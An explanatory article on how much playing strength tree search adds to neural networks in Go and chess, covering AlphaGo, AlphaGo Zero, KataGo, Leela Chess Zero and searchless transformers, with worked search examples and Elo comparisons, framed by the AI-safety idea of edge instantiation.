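# How much playing strength search adds to a neural network in Go, chess and other games

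## Policy networks, value networks and tree search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The tree search explores possible continuations of the game, often hundreds or thousands of positions per move, and uses the network to evaluate them. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), works the same way, as do the open-source programs KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) for chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this combination a "search-eval architecture". One such design learned all three games, but each game needed its own training run, and a network trained on chess plays Go badly.

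The program can also play without search by choosing the move the network rates most probable. How much of these programs' strength comes from the network's first choice, and how much from search using its evaluations?

AI safety researchers ask how much search adds because of a hypothesised failure called edge instantiation. *Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines it as the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be a weird extreme, far from what the person who wrote the score had in mind. For example, if an agent told to fill a cauldron gets a score that rises with the amount of water, flooding the workplace scores higher than adding four buckets and stopping. The failure is easiest to picture in a system where a search maximises an evaluator's score, because the search will select the evaluator's mistakes whenever they score high. Go and chess programs have roughly that structure,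 and researchers have measured their playing strength with the search on and off.

### One network, two outputs

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write AlphaGo Zero's network as a function:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, encoded as 17 layers of zeros and ones that mark each player's stones over the last eight board states and whose turn it is. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point of the 19×19 board and one for passing. The output v is a number between −1 (the player to move will certainly lose) and +1 (certainly win). The scoring used for Go does not allow draws, so v = 0.5 means a 75% chance of winning. Chess and shogi have draws, so in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), v estimates the expected result,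 with a draw worth 0. Lc0's network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and its search combines them into one number.

In AlphaGo Zero, the "policy network" and "value network" are two outputs of the same network. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had two separate networks and judged positions partly by rollouts, fast games that the program played out to the end. AlphaGo Zero dropped both features (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). A shared stack of 20 or 40 blocks of layers does nearly all the computation, and two small branches at the top produce the policy p and the value v. When Silver and colleagues compared the two arrangements on the same training games, merging the networks made move prediction slightly less accurate, but it reduced the error of the value output and added about 600 rating points. The value output shares most of its weights with the policy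 and is the search's only source of scores, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game and the rules settle the result.

### How the search picks a move

The search grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are legal moves. For every move a from a position s, it stores a visit count N(s,a), an average evaluation Q(s,a) and a prior P(s,a), which is the probability the policy output assigned to the move. One round of tree growth is called a simulation, though Lc0's developers use the term "visit" and KataGo's author uses "playout". Each simulation carries out the first three steps below, and the fourth happens once, after all the simulations.

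1. Select. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s,a)), until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree. ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant.
2. Expand and evaluate. The network runs once on the new position. Its p supplies the priors for the moves from there, and its v is the evaluation.
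3. Back up. The search carries v back along the path to the root, switching its sign between the two players' turns. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average of all the evaluations collected beneath it.
4. Play. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits from the root.

In the selection rule, Q favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second term favours moves with a high prior and few visits. The second term shrinks as a move collects visits and, while the move goes unvisited, grows with the square root of total visits across all moves. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to Q. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, uses c = 1.1.

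The averaging in the third step distinguishes these programs from older chess engines, which use alpha-beta search. Alpha-beta search assumes the best reply at every turn and passes a single position's evaluation up to the root. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues argue that this carries a neural evaluator's largest errors to the root, whereas errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions. They give this as a reason why their design works but report no experiment that isolates the effect. The argument has some bearing on edge instantiation, since a search that averages is less exposed to a single badly wrong evaluation than a search that takes the extreme. The protection is partial because the selection step keeps steering simulations towards positions that have scored well, which biases the sample being averaged.

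### A two-move example

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B. The policy output gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, so a program without search plays A. Suppose also that every position the search reaches after A evaluates at 0.1, and every position after B at 0.5, both from the point of view of the player choosing between A and B. Real evaluations vary from position to position, but fixed ones keep the arithmetic short. Let c be 1. An unvisited move has no average yet, so its Q counts as 0, which is AlphaZero's convention according to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*.

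| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move explored | Visits afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (tie, given to the higher prior) | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | A | 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.40 | A | 5, 0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.45 | B | 5, 1 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.74 | B | 5, 2 |
| 11 | 0.52 | 0.61 | B | 5, 6 |
| 14 | 0.581 | 0.580 | A | 6, 8 |

The first five simulations all go to A because its prior is higher. By the sixth, B's score has risen to 0.2 × √5 = 0.45, while A's is 0.1 + 0.8 × √5 / 6 = 0.40, so the search tries B. The evaluation is 0.5, and most later simulations go to B, which overtakes A in visits at the eleventh simulation. The search still returns to A occasionally, as at the fourteenth, because the second term in A's score never reaches zero.

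A search that stopped after five simulations would have played A. A search of 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used for each move in training, would visit B about 745 times and A about 55 times. Only the value output overturns the first choice. If the 0.5 were wrong and A were the better move, the same steps would lead the program away from the correct move.

The initial value given to unvisited moves affects how soon this happens. Lc0 and KataGo use the parent position's average evaluation, minus a deduction that grows with the total prior of the moves already searched. Lc0's stated reason is that moves with lower priors are likely to be worse.

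### How the network learns from the search

AlphaGo Zero's network starts with random weights and learns from games that the program plays against itself. In every position the program runs a search, of 1,600 simulations in the main training runs, and makes a move according to the visit counts. For the first 30 moves of a game it draws the move at random in proportion to the counts, so that the games differ from one another; after that it takes the most visited one. It also mixes some random noise into the priors at the root, which gives unlikely moves a chance of a visit. For each position the program then stores the position s, the search's distribution of visits π, and the eventual result z, which is +1 or −1 for the player who was to move. Training adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity small:

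(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value output towards actual game results, and the second pulls the policy output p towards the visit distribution π. The third, scaled by a small constant k, keeps the weights from growing too large. The updated network guides the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats. Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for about three days and 4.9 million games, then again with a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. A new network started generating games only after it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped that test and updated a single network continuously.

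In the two-move example, π would be about 7% for A and 93% for B. Training on it shifts the policy output towards B. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with a preference for B and can spend its simulations looking for an even better move. The network thus learns to approximate in one evaluation the result of a search that took 1,600. Any test of play with the search switched off therefore removes the computation spent on each move but keeps the benefit of the searches done during training. The value output also reflects those searches, because it was trained to predict the results of games in which both players used search.

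The new information in this loop comes from the evaluations. Wu points out that if all moves had the same value, the search would distribute visits roughly in proportion to the prior, and the policy would learn to copy itself. Differences in value move the visit counts away from the prior. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, state that the search improves on the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough.

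The value output becomes accurate slowly because each game gives it only one noisy result, while each position gives the policy a whole distribution of visits to learn from. Shorter searches would allow more games and so more results, but the policy needs long searches, since a short one rarely departs far enough from the prior to teach it anything. Wu therefore gave KataGo a full search on only a quarter of its turns, capped at 600 and later 1,000 positions in the tree, and trained only on those turns. The other turns used a quick search, capped at 100 and later 200 positions, to finish the games sooner. Trudeau and Bowling instead started many of the practice games from stored positions partway through earlier games, which made the games shorter and the results more plentiful. In Connect Four and in Go on a 9×9 board, their version learned more than standard AlphaZero from the same amount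 of training.

### Three ways to play from one network

A trained network of this kind can choose a move in three ways.

Policy-only play selects the move with the highest probability in p. It runs the network once per move and does not use v.

One-move value play ignores the policy output p. The program runs the network on the position after each legal move and picks the move whose position has the lowest value for the opponent. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to define a player that has only a predictor of position values. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so choosing one takes about 30 runs of the network. On an empty Go board, it takes 362.

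Full search uses both the policy and value outputs, and the amount of computation depends on how many simulations the user allows. In their comparison of chess programs, Ruoss and colleagues gave the searching versions 400 simulations per move. That requires about 13 times as many network runs as looking one move ahead and choosing the move with the best value.

The two methods that need less computation, policy-only play and one-move value play, both count as searchless because neither looks further ahead than the next move. Policy-only play never ranks options by the evaluator's score, while one-move value play does little else. It takes the maximum over a few dozen evaluations, with no averaging to reduce the effect of an error in any of them. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky argues that a single maximising stage anywhere in an agent's reasoning is enough to select an extreme option.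 By that standard, a program without tree search still contains a maximiser unless the value output is removed too.

### Reading Elo ratings

Nearly every comparison between these ways of playing comes as a gap in Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the Elo model predicts that the stronger player's average score per game will be

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A prediction of 76% in chess could therefore mean 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses in a hundred games. The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers print this formula with the exponential function in place of the power of ten. Read literally, their version would make a 200-point gap worth only 62%, but the AlphaGo Zero paper equates 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, which fits base ten.

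| Elo gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Where the gap occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | a convenient yardstick |
| 566 | 96% | Leela Chess Zero, policy-only play against 400 simulations |
| 693 | 98% | AlphaZero at chess, policy-only play against 400 simulations |
| 2,130 | all but about 1 point in 210,000 | AlphaGo Zero, policy-only play against full search |

Ruoss and colleagues measured the two chess gaps. The Go gap is the difference between the ratings of 3,055 and 5,185 that Silver and colleagues reported.

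The figure of 1 in 210,000 in the last row is an extrapolation from the rating model. Testing it directly would take hundreds of thousands of games, and in a match of ordinary length the stronger side would win every game. The regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, treat the rating difference behind a perfect score as indeterminate, and their conversion table rounds the expected score to 1.0 for any gap above 735 points. (The table agrees with the formula at 200 points and is slightly higher at 566 and 693, where it gives 98% and 99%.) A gap of 2,130 points therefore has to be estimated by chaining together results through opponents of intermediate strength. The gap is certainly enormous, but its exact size depends on the other programs in the tournament and on the shape of the assumed curve.

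Ratings from different pools of players cannot be compared. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained earned a rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess, but 2,299 against other programs there. They suggest several possible reasons: people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups seldom meet and so their ratings may have drifted apart, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Ratings can also be distorted when the pool consists of versions of the same program. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high, which they attribute to "self-play bias". A 500-point gain also means something different in chess than in Go, because frequent draws between strong chess players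 compress the chess scale, as Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaZero paper.

Elo also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that the model also needs rating gaps to add up exactly, and that it can put players in the wrong order even when the game is perfectly transitive. Suppose X scores 55% against both Y and Z, while Y scores 95% against Z. If each pair plays once, Y averages 1.40 points from its two games and X averages 1.10. Elo therefore rates Y above X, because Y's large advantage over Z outweighs its small disadvantage against X. Chess and Go are generally considered mostly transitive, so Elo is a fair guide to how a program will do against opponents like those it has already met. But an opponent that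 has found a particular weakness in a program may beat it despite having a much lower rating.

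## Go programs with the search switched off

### AlphaGo with parts removed

DeepMind first measured network and search separately in the original AlphaGo, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. Its developers could remove the policy network, the value network or the rollouts. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a tournament that included seven variants. Each ran on one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips (GPUs) and had up to 5 seconds per move. The policy network had learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from about 30 million positions played on KGS, an online Go server, and its predictions were correct 57% of the time.

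| What the variant used | Rating | Compared with policy-only play |
|---|---|---|
| Search with rollouts | 1,457 | −60 |
| Policy network, no search | 1,517 | 0 |
| Search with value network | 1,655 | +138 |
| Search with value network and rollouts | 2,077 | +560 |
| Search with policy network and value network | 2,177 | +660 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | 2,416 | +899 |
| Search with all three | 2,890 | +1,373 |

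The searching variants without the policy network still had priors, but these came from a much simpler model based on small patterns of stones.

The whole program stood 1,373 points above its own policy network, and it needed both the value network and rollouts to reach that level. With only the value network evaluating positions, as in the later AlphaGo Zero, search added 660 points. Silver and colleagues think the two evaluators complement each other because the value network approximates the results of games between strong but slow players, while a rollout gives the exact result of a game between weak but fast ones. Search helped little without a good policy to direct it. The variant that searched with rollouts alone lost 78% of its games against the policy network, which ran once per move.

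DeepMind also trained a stronger version of the policy network in the table by further self-play. Without search, it beat the original in more than 80% of games, a margin of at least 240 points. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source tree-search program with an amateur rank of 2 dan. Measured from this stronger network, the gain from search would have been about 1,100 points. But the full program played better when the weaker network supplied its priors, so a policy's strength on its own is an unreliable guide to how useful it is inside a search. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because human players choose from a diverse set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

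Earlier Go networks had shown smaller gains from search. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer policy network on professional games, and without search it beat the traditional program GnuGo in 97% of games. The best network trained only on human games had won 11% of its games against Pachi. In *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go* (2015), a 6-layer policy network with tree search did about as well against Pachi as a 12-layer network without it. With search, the 12-layer network matched another group's network that used no search but had three times as many filters per layer and took in more information about the position.

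*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that tree search also greatly improved the play of a later Go network trained only on human games. In the main comparison, both players chose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, which handicaps a policy that would do better by always playing its first choice. When both players favoured their top choices much more strongly, the searching player still won about as often.

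### AlphaGo Zero's network on its own

After training AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues entered its 40-block network in a tournament twice, once with search and once choosing moves from its policy alone. It was rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without, a gap of 2,130 points.

Every program had 5 seconds per move, and AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Silver and colleagues do not give the number of simulations this allowed, but in self-play the program ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed it would run roughly 20,000 in 5 seconds, though this estimate could be off by a factor of a few in either direction. The self-play speed was reported for the training run of the 20-block network, and a 40-block network needs about twice the computation per evaluation, which would lower the number. However, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial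 Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, cite a speed of 16,000 simulations per second for AlphaZero, which would give 80,000 in 5 seconds.

Without search, running once per move, AlphaGo Zero's network came close to the strength of AlphaGo Fan, the DeepMind program that beat Fan Hui in 2015. AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 GPUs, rated 3,144 in the same tournament, 89 points higher. The 89-point gap implies an expected score of about 37% for AlphaGo Zero's network. Against AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and rated 3,739, its expected score is 2%.

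These predictions use the Elo formula with a power of ten, which fits the 2016 paper's statement that a 230-point lead means a 79% chance of winning. The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with a power of e. With that version, a policy-only player with a 2,130-point deficit would win about one game in 200 instead of one in 210,000.

Silver and colleagues fixed the ratings of several older programs at their 2016 values, so the two tournaments are roughly comparable. From the first tournament to the second, policy-only play rose from 1,517 to 3,055, while the full program on a single machine rose from 2,890 to 5,185. The gain from search therefore grew from 1,373 to 2,130 points, even though the new network had learned from millions of searches. Better evaluations probably account for part of this increase, since search with the value network alone had added only 660 points in 2016. But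 the hardware and search settings also changed, so the results can't show how much each factor contributed.

### Two estimates of KataGo's strength without search

AlphaGo Zero never played a public match without search, but KataGo has played people on KGS that way. Wang and colleagues, who trained adversarial programs to beat KataGo, estimated its strength in two independent ways. The network they tried to beat, Latest, has 40 blocks and was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating when they ran their main experiments.

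Wang and colleagues first estimated the network's strength from three accounts on the Go server KGS that ran a slightly earlier version without search. These accounts ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on the server. Wang and colleagues identified eight people ranked between 22nd and 54th there whose European rankings they could look up, and those ranged from 6th to 78th. They concluded that the network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

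KGS rankings are an imprecise measure of strength, though. The person ranked 10th in Europe was 53rd on the server, well below the KataGo accounts, while the person ranked 39th in Europe was above them. Wang and colleagues also give reasons why the server's rankings may mislead. People concentrate less there than in tournaments, which makes the program look stronger than it is. It may also look weaker than it is, because some people may cheat by consulting an AI and anyone can play the same unchanging program repeatedly until they find its weaknesses.

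The second estimate links the network to human professionals through other programs. It starts from ELF OpenGo, an open-source program from Facebook that won all 20 games against four leading professionals. The professionals' ratings come from the website Go Ratings. The table lists the comparisons down to KataGo without search and then adds search back.

| Player | Basis for the rating | Rating |
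|---|---|---|
| Best human player | Go Ratings, 2022 | 3,845 |
| ELF OpenGo prototype, 80,000 simulations | assumed to beat the best human at least 90% of the time | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo final version, 80,000 simulations | about 150 points stronger than the prototype | 4,395 |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 80,000 simulations | slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo at 1,600 simulations each; assumed equal here | 4,395 |
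| KataGo's 2019 network, 1,600 simulations | extrapolated loss of 834 points | 3,561 |
| Latest, no search | won 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network at 1,600 simulations: 823 points weaker | 2,738 |
| Latest, 8 simulations | 325 points above no search | 3,063 |
| Latest, 512 simulations | 1,762 points above no search | 4,500 |

The 27 wins are the most reliable part of the estimate. A win rate of 0.84% corresponds to a deficit of a little over 820 points, though with so few wins, chance makes that figure uncertain by roughly 65 points either way.

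The link to human players is the weaker part of the chain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a 20–0 record does not fully justify their assumed 90% win rate, because statistically it supports a rate of at least 83%. The opponents also ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, while the chain needs a win rate against the top-ranked player. A program that scored 83% against those four would be about 280 points above them, but the chain places the actual program 400 points above the top-ranked player. The chain could also underestimate the program, because an unbeaten record sets no upper limit on its strength.

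The 834-point extrapolation contributes the most uncertainty. It covers a 50-fold reduction in search, from 80,000 simulations to 1,600, and assumes that each doubling changes strength by the same amount, about 148 points. KataGo's project page gives a rule of thumb of 150 to 250 points for each doubling of speed, which would make the difference 850 to 1,400 points. A difference of 1,400 points would put the searchless network near 2,160. However, the project's rating games use hundreds of simulations per move, and the rule may not hold for searches of tens of thousands.

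Both methods support the description in Wang and colleagues' appendix that the network without search plays like a weak professional. In their main text they call it "competitive with top professionals", which is inconsistent with their own numbers. At a rating of 2,738, the network would be expected to win about one game in 590 against the world's best player, rated 3,845, and to score 20% against the top European professional, rated 2,979. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the level as that of a "top-100 European professional", which is close to the KGS result.

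The 1,762-point gain from 512 simulations is more reliable than either rating, because an error in the human anchor would shift both ratings equally. The search raises the program from the edge of professional strength to more than 600 points above the best human, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it passes human level at around 128 simulations. Their games against other programs are consistent with this estimate. ELF OpenGo with 80,000 simulations and Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, with up to 40,000, each beat Latest at 128 simulations in most games. These tests don't measure the strength of Leela Zero's policy alone, because it played only with search.

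KataGo's networks have improved considerably since then. Its developers released a larger 28-block design in 2024 and switched self-play to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in August 2026. By November 2026 a transformer was the project's strongest network. The project rates new networks by playing them against one another with several hundred simulations per move, and it publishes no ratings for play without search. Its ratings therefore show that the new networks are stronger with search, but not how well their policies play alone.

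### How often search changes the move

Match results show the total effect of search on a game, but not how often search changes a move. In *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) compared the first choice of KataGo's policy network with the move preferred after a long search in each position. The simpler of their two measures, the hit rate, is the share of positions in which the two moves are the same.

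One study ran 100,000 simulations on every position of four games: a famous game from 1846, a 2016 game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a 2019 professional title game and an amateur game. Across four KataGo networks, the search kept the network's first choice in 53% to 64% of positions. For the strongest network, the final 40-block version, the range was 58% to 64%. In the 325 positions of the 1846 game, the search kept that network's first choice 209 times and changed it 116 times.

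When the search changes the network's move, the new move may be no better, because many Go positions offer several moves of nearly equal value. But a player who makes more than a hundred moves in a game can lose by getting only a few wrong, so the network alone can choose the same move as the search most of the time and still have a much lower rating.

The other measure takes account of the whole probability distribution. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy p and the search's distribution of visits π:

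D(p‖π) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / π(a) )

The sum runs over the possible moves a. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the search's visits move away from the policy's probabilities. In the earlier two-move example, the policy gave A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the search visited them 55 and 745 times in 800 simulations. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.069) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.931), or about 1.66. In a real search many legal moves receive no visits, so the formula would divide by zero. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen avoid this by keeping only the moves that the search visited and rescaling each set of probabilities to add up to 1.

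They calculated the divergence for one random position from each of 915 games between strong amateurs, again with 100,000 simulations. The average was smaller for a late 40-block network than for an early 20-block one, as one would expect if training moves the policy closer to the results of search. However, the largest divergences, which occurred in a few unusual positions, were greater for the stronger 40-block network.

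Both measures depend on how long the search runs, and there is no natural point at which to stop it. When Egri-Nagy and Törmänen analysed a single position with different amounts of search, the divergence kept rising beyond the shortest searches. Both measures also judge the policy against the search, even where the search is wrong.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo on Go endgames that a specialised solver can work out exactly, which provides a standard that does not depend on KataGo itself. They counted how often it chose an optimal move, using a weak 6-block network and a strong 18-block network of a newer type than Latest, each without search and with 100 simulations.

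| Test set | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 simulations | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| The same problems, redrawn for the solver | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfectly played games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 simpler endgames | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

On the two sets of hard problems, search raised the strong network's score by about 15 percentage points and the weak one's by about 5. This agrees with the comparison of the two AlphaGo programs, in which the better network also gained more from search. But each of those sets has only 22 problems, so 15 points is about three more correct answers. On the easiest endgames, the strong network had almost no room to improve.

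Network quality mattered more than a short search. The strong network without search beat the weak network with 100 simulations on all four sets. With 102,400 simulations per position, the weak network reached only about 60% on the hard problems, roughly what the strong one achieved in a single run. Longer searches did not reliably help the strong network, and in some positions they replaced a winning move with a losing one.

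### Anchors, opponents and computation

Estimates of a program's strength against humans can vary widely when they rely on another program as the link to human ranks. Wang and colleagues show this with a copy of AlphaZero that plays with 800 simulations and has never faced a person. Using Pachi at one setting as the link, they estimate its rating at 3,813, almost equal to the best human's. The estimate falls to 3,419 when Pachi runs more simulations and to 3,174 when the link is GnuGo, a weaker program, so the range is about 640 points. Claims that a policy-only player is "professional" or "top-100" depend on links of this kind, and an error of that size would cover most of the gap between a modest professional and a champion.

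Games against professionals can measure a program's level with fewer intermediate comparisons. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports commissioned games between professionals and a transformer-based Go program, which also played KataGo and members of the public. The games against KataGo gave the program a rating of about 3,877, but with 32,768 simulations per move. Similar games between professionals and KataGo with its search switched off would settle the disagreement over KataGo's level more directly than another match between programs.

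The size of the gain from search also depends on the opponent. In the 2016 tournament, the AlphaGo variant that searched with the value network and rollouts, but had no policy network, rated 560 Elo points above policy-only play. The Elo model predicts a score of about 4% for the policy-only player in a match between the two, but it won 48% of the games (95% interval 33% to 65%), so search gave no measurable advantage there. Against the commercial program Crazy Stone, however, the searching variant won 80% of its games and the policy-only player won 8%.

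KataGo's developers warn that their ratings may be mildly inflated because the networks play only one another, and the 1,762-point gain comes from such games. When a program with search plays the same network without it, the priors in its tree accurately predict its opponent's moves, so it can plan around replies that a different opponent would not make. This probably widens the gap, but none of these tournaments measures by how much. The AlphaGo Zero result is less exposed to this bias because that tournament included older programs and games against two human professionals.

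The two sides in an on/off match also use very different amounts of computation. In the AlphaGo Zero tournament, one side ran the network once per move and the other perhaps 20,000 times. The gap of 2,130 points measures how much strength a finished program loses when its search is switched off. It does not compare search with other uses of the same computation, such as running a much larger network.

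Developers choose a program's network to work well inside a search, where speed counts, so it may not be the strongest network for playing without one. In the 2016 experiments, Silver and colleagues tested a wider policy network that averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board. Playing without search, it beat AlphaGo's standard network in 69% of games. Inside the search it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, so the program could examine far fewer positions.

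In Husna and Müller's tests, too, a better network was a better use of a small computing budget than search. Their strong network took 64 seconds to analyse 126 positions with 100 simulations each, and their weak one took 1.2 seconds. Running the strong network once therefore takes very roughly half as long as a 100-simulation search with the weak one, yet it found an optimal move in 94% of those positions, compared with 84% for the weak network with search. None of the Go tournaments made this comparison at the budgets AlphaGo Zero used, because none included a player without search whose network was large enough to use the full 5 seconds.

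## Chess programs with the search switched off

Chess tournaments, unlike the Go tournaments, have included a large network that spends a lot of computation on each move without searching. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, reports a tournament between AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and a transformer with 270 million parameters that uses one-move value play. AlphaZero and Leela each took part in three forms, which makes this the most direct measurement of what search adds in chess.

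### What 400 simulations add

Every pair of players played 400 games. Ruoss and colleagues set the rating scale by assigning the transformer 2,299 points, its rating against other programs on Lichess.

| | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-only play | 1,777 | 2,292 |
| One-move value play | 1,992 | 2,418 |
| 400 simulations | 2,470 | 2,858 |
| Gain from one look at each legal move | 215 | 126 |
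| Further gain from deeper search | 478 | 440 |
| Whole gain | 693 | 566 |

Looking one move ahead, at every legal move, provides 31% of the strength AlphaZero gains from search and 22% of what Leela gains. The rest requires deeper search. Leela with 400 simulations has an expected score of 93% against a version of itself that looks only one move ahead.

The same network plays better through its value output than through its policy output, probably because value play runs the network on the position after each possible move, while policy play runs it only on the current position. One-move value play ignores the policy output, whereas the search uses both outputs, so it isn't quite a halfway stage between policy play and the full search. A player that looked one move ahead and also used the policy might beat either searchless version, and some of the "deeper search" gain would then belong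 in the row above.

The gain splits differently on puzzles. In the first version of the paper, AlphaZero solved 61.0% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles with its policy alone, 82.1% with one-move value play and 95.8% with 400 simulations. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found every move of the solution. One-move value play supplied 21 of the 35 percentage points gained, possibly because many puzzles depend on a tactic that becomes visible once the first move is played, whereas whole games also depend on quieter decisions.

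The rating gaps are less exact than they look in the table. The first version of the paper used the same anchor, the same 400 simulations and the same number of games per pair, but AlphaZero's ratings in it were 1,620, 1,853 and 2,502. The gap between the lowest and highest is 882 points, 189 more than in the later version. The stated margins of 15 to 22 points cover only chance variation in the game results. The later version also added Leela's three players, and a player's rating depends on who else is in the pool. It seems safest to treat each gap as uncertain by a couple of hundred points.

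Both gaps also understate what search adds in serious play, because 400 simulations is a very small search. Silver and colleagues report that in its 2017 match against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and had a minute for each move. That is about 4.8 million positions per move, 12,000 times as many as in this tournament.

KataGo gained 1,762 Elo points from 512 simulations in Go, two to three times the chess figures. But draws compress the Elo scale in chess, and chess games are shorter, so a small advantage on each move has fewer chances to decide the result. The difference therefore does not show that search matters less in chess.

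### Leela's policy from 2021 to 2024

Leela Chess Zero's developers have recorded how strongly each new network plays from its policy alone. Their *Transformer Progress* compares four transformers with T78, the project's strongest convolutional network.

| Network | Date | Parameters (millions) | Operations per run (billions) | Policy-only rating relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | 194.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
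| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 7.6 | +270 |

In a convolutional network, each layer passes information between neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop in one corner of the board needs at least seven layers to reach the opposite corner. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to connect every square to every other in a single layer.

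That change alone added little strength, since BT1 only matched T78, though with less than half the computation. BT2 was 110 points stronger than BT1, despite being slightly smaller. Its developers had increased the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) and added a module called smolgen, which adjusts the links between squares to suit the position. For example, the link between two distant squares matters less when pawns block the lines between them. BT4 is mostly a larger version of BT3.

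Policy-only play improved by 270 points in a little over two years, while the computation per move fell by almost 40%. By comparison, 400 simulations added 566 points to Leela's strength in the Ruoss tournament.

Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) also compares the Leela team's networks with the 270-million-parameter transformer on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2,200 and 2,800. Leela's newest networks did better than the transformer when both used one-move value play. BT4 did better even with policy-only play, which runs the network once per position, while the transformer needs a run for each legal move. The team reports that value play is typically about 150 Elo points stronger than policy-only play on these puzzles, which is between the gains of 126 and 215 points in the tournament.

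The comparison with the transformer is inexact because the Leela team took the transformer's scores from a chart in the DeepMind paper and didn't run it on the same sample. In later tests on the full set of 10,000 puzzles, which includes easier ones, the transformer solved 94.2% and a network of BT4's design, playing from its policy, solved 93.5%, with overlapping margins of error.

Puzzle scores are a poor measure of playing strength. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained the released BT4 network further on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on 100,000 unseen puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength without search fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

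### The Chessformer tournament

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report the highest searchless ratings so far. They tested a 191-million-parameter transformer they call Leela-CF and an older convolutional network from the Leela project. These two match BT4 and T78 in size and computation. Each pair of players played 200 games, and the rating of the 270-million-parameter transformer was again fixed at 2,299.

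| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, one-move value play | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Leela-CF, policy-only play | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
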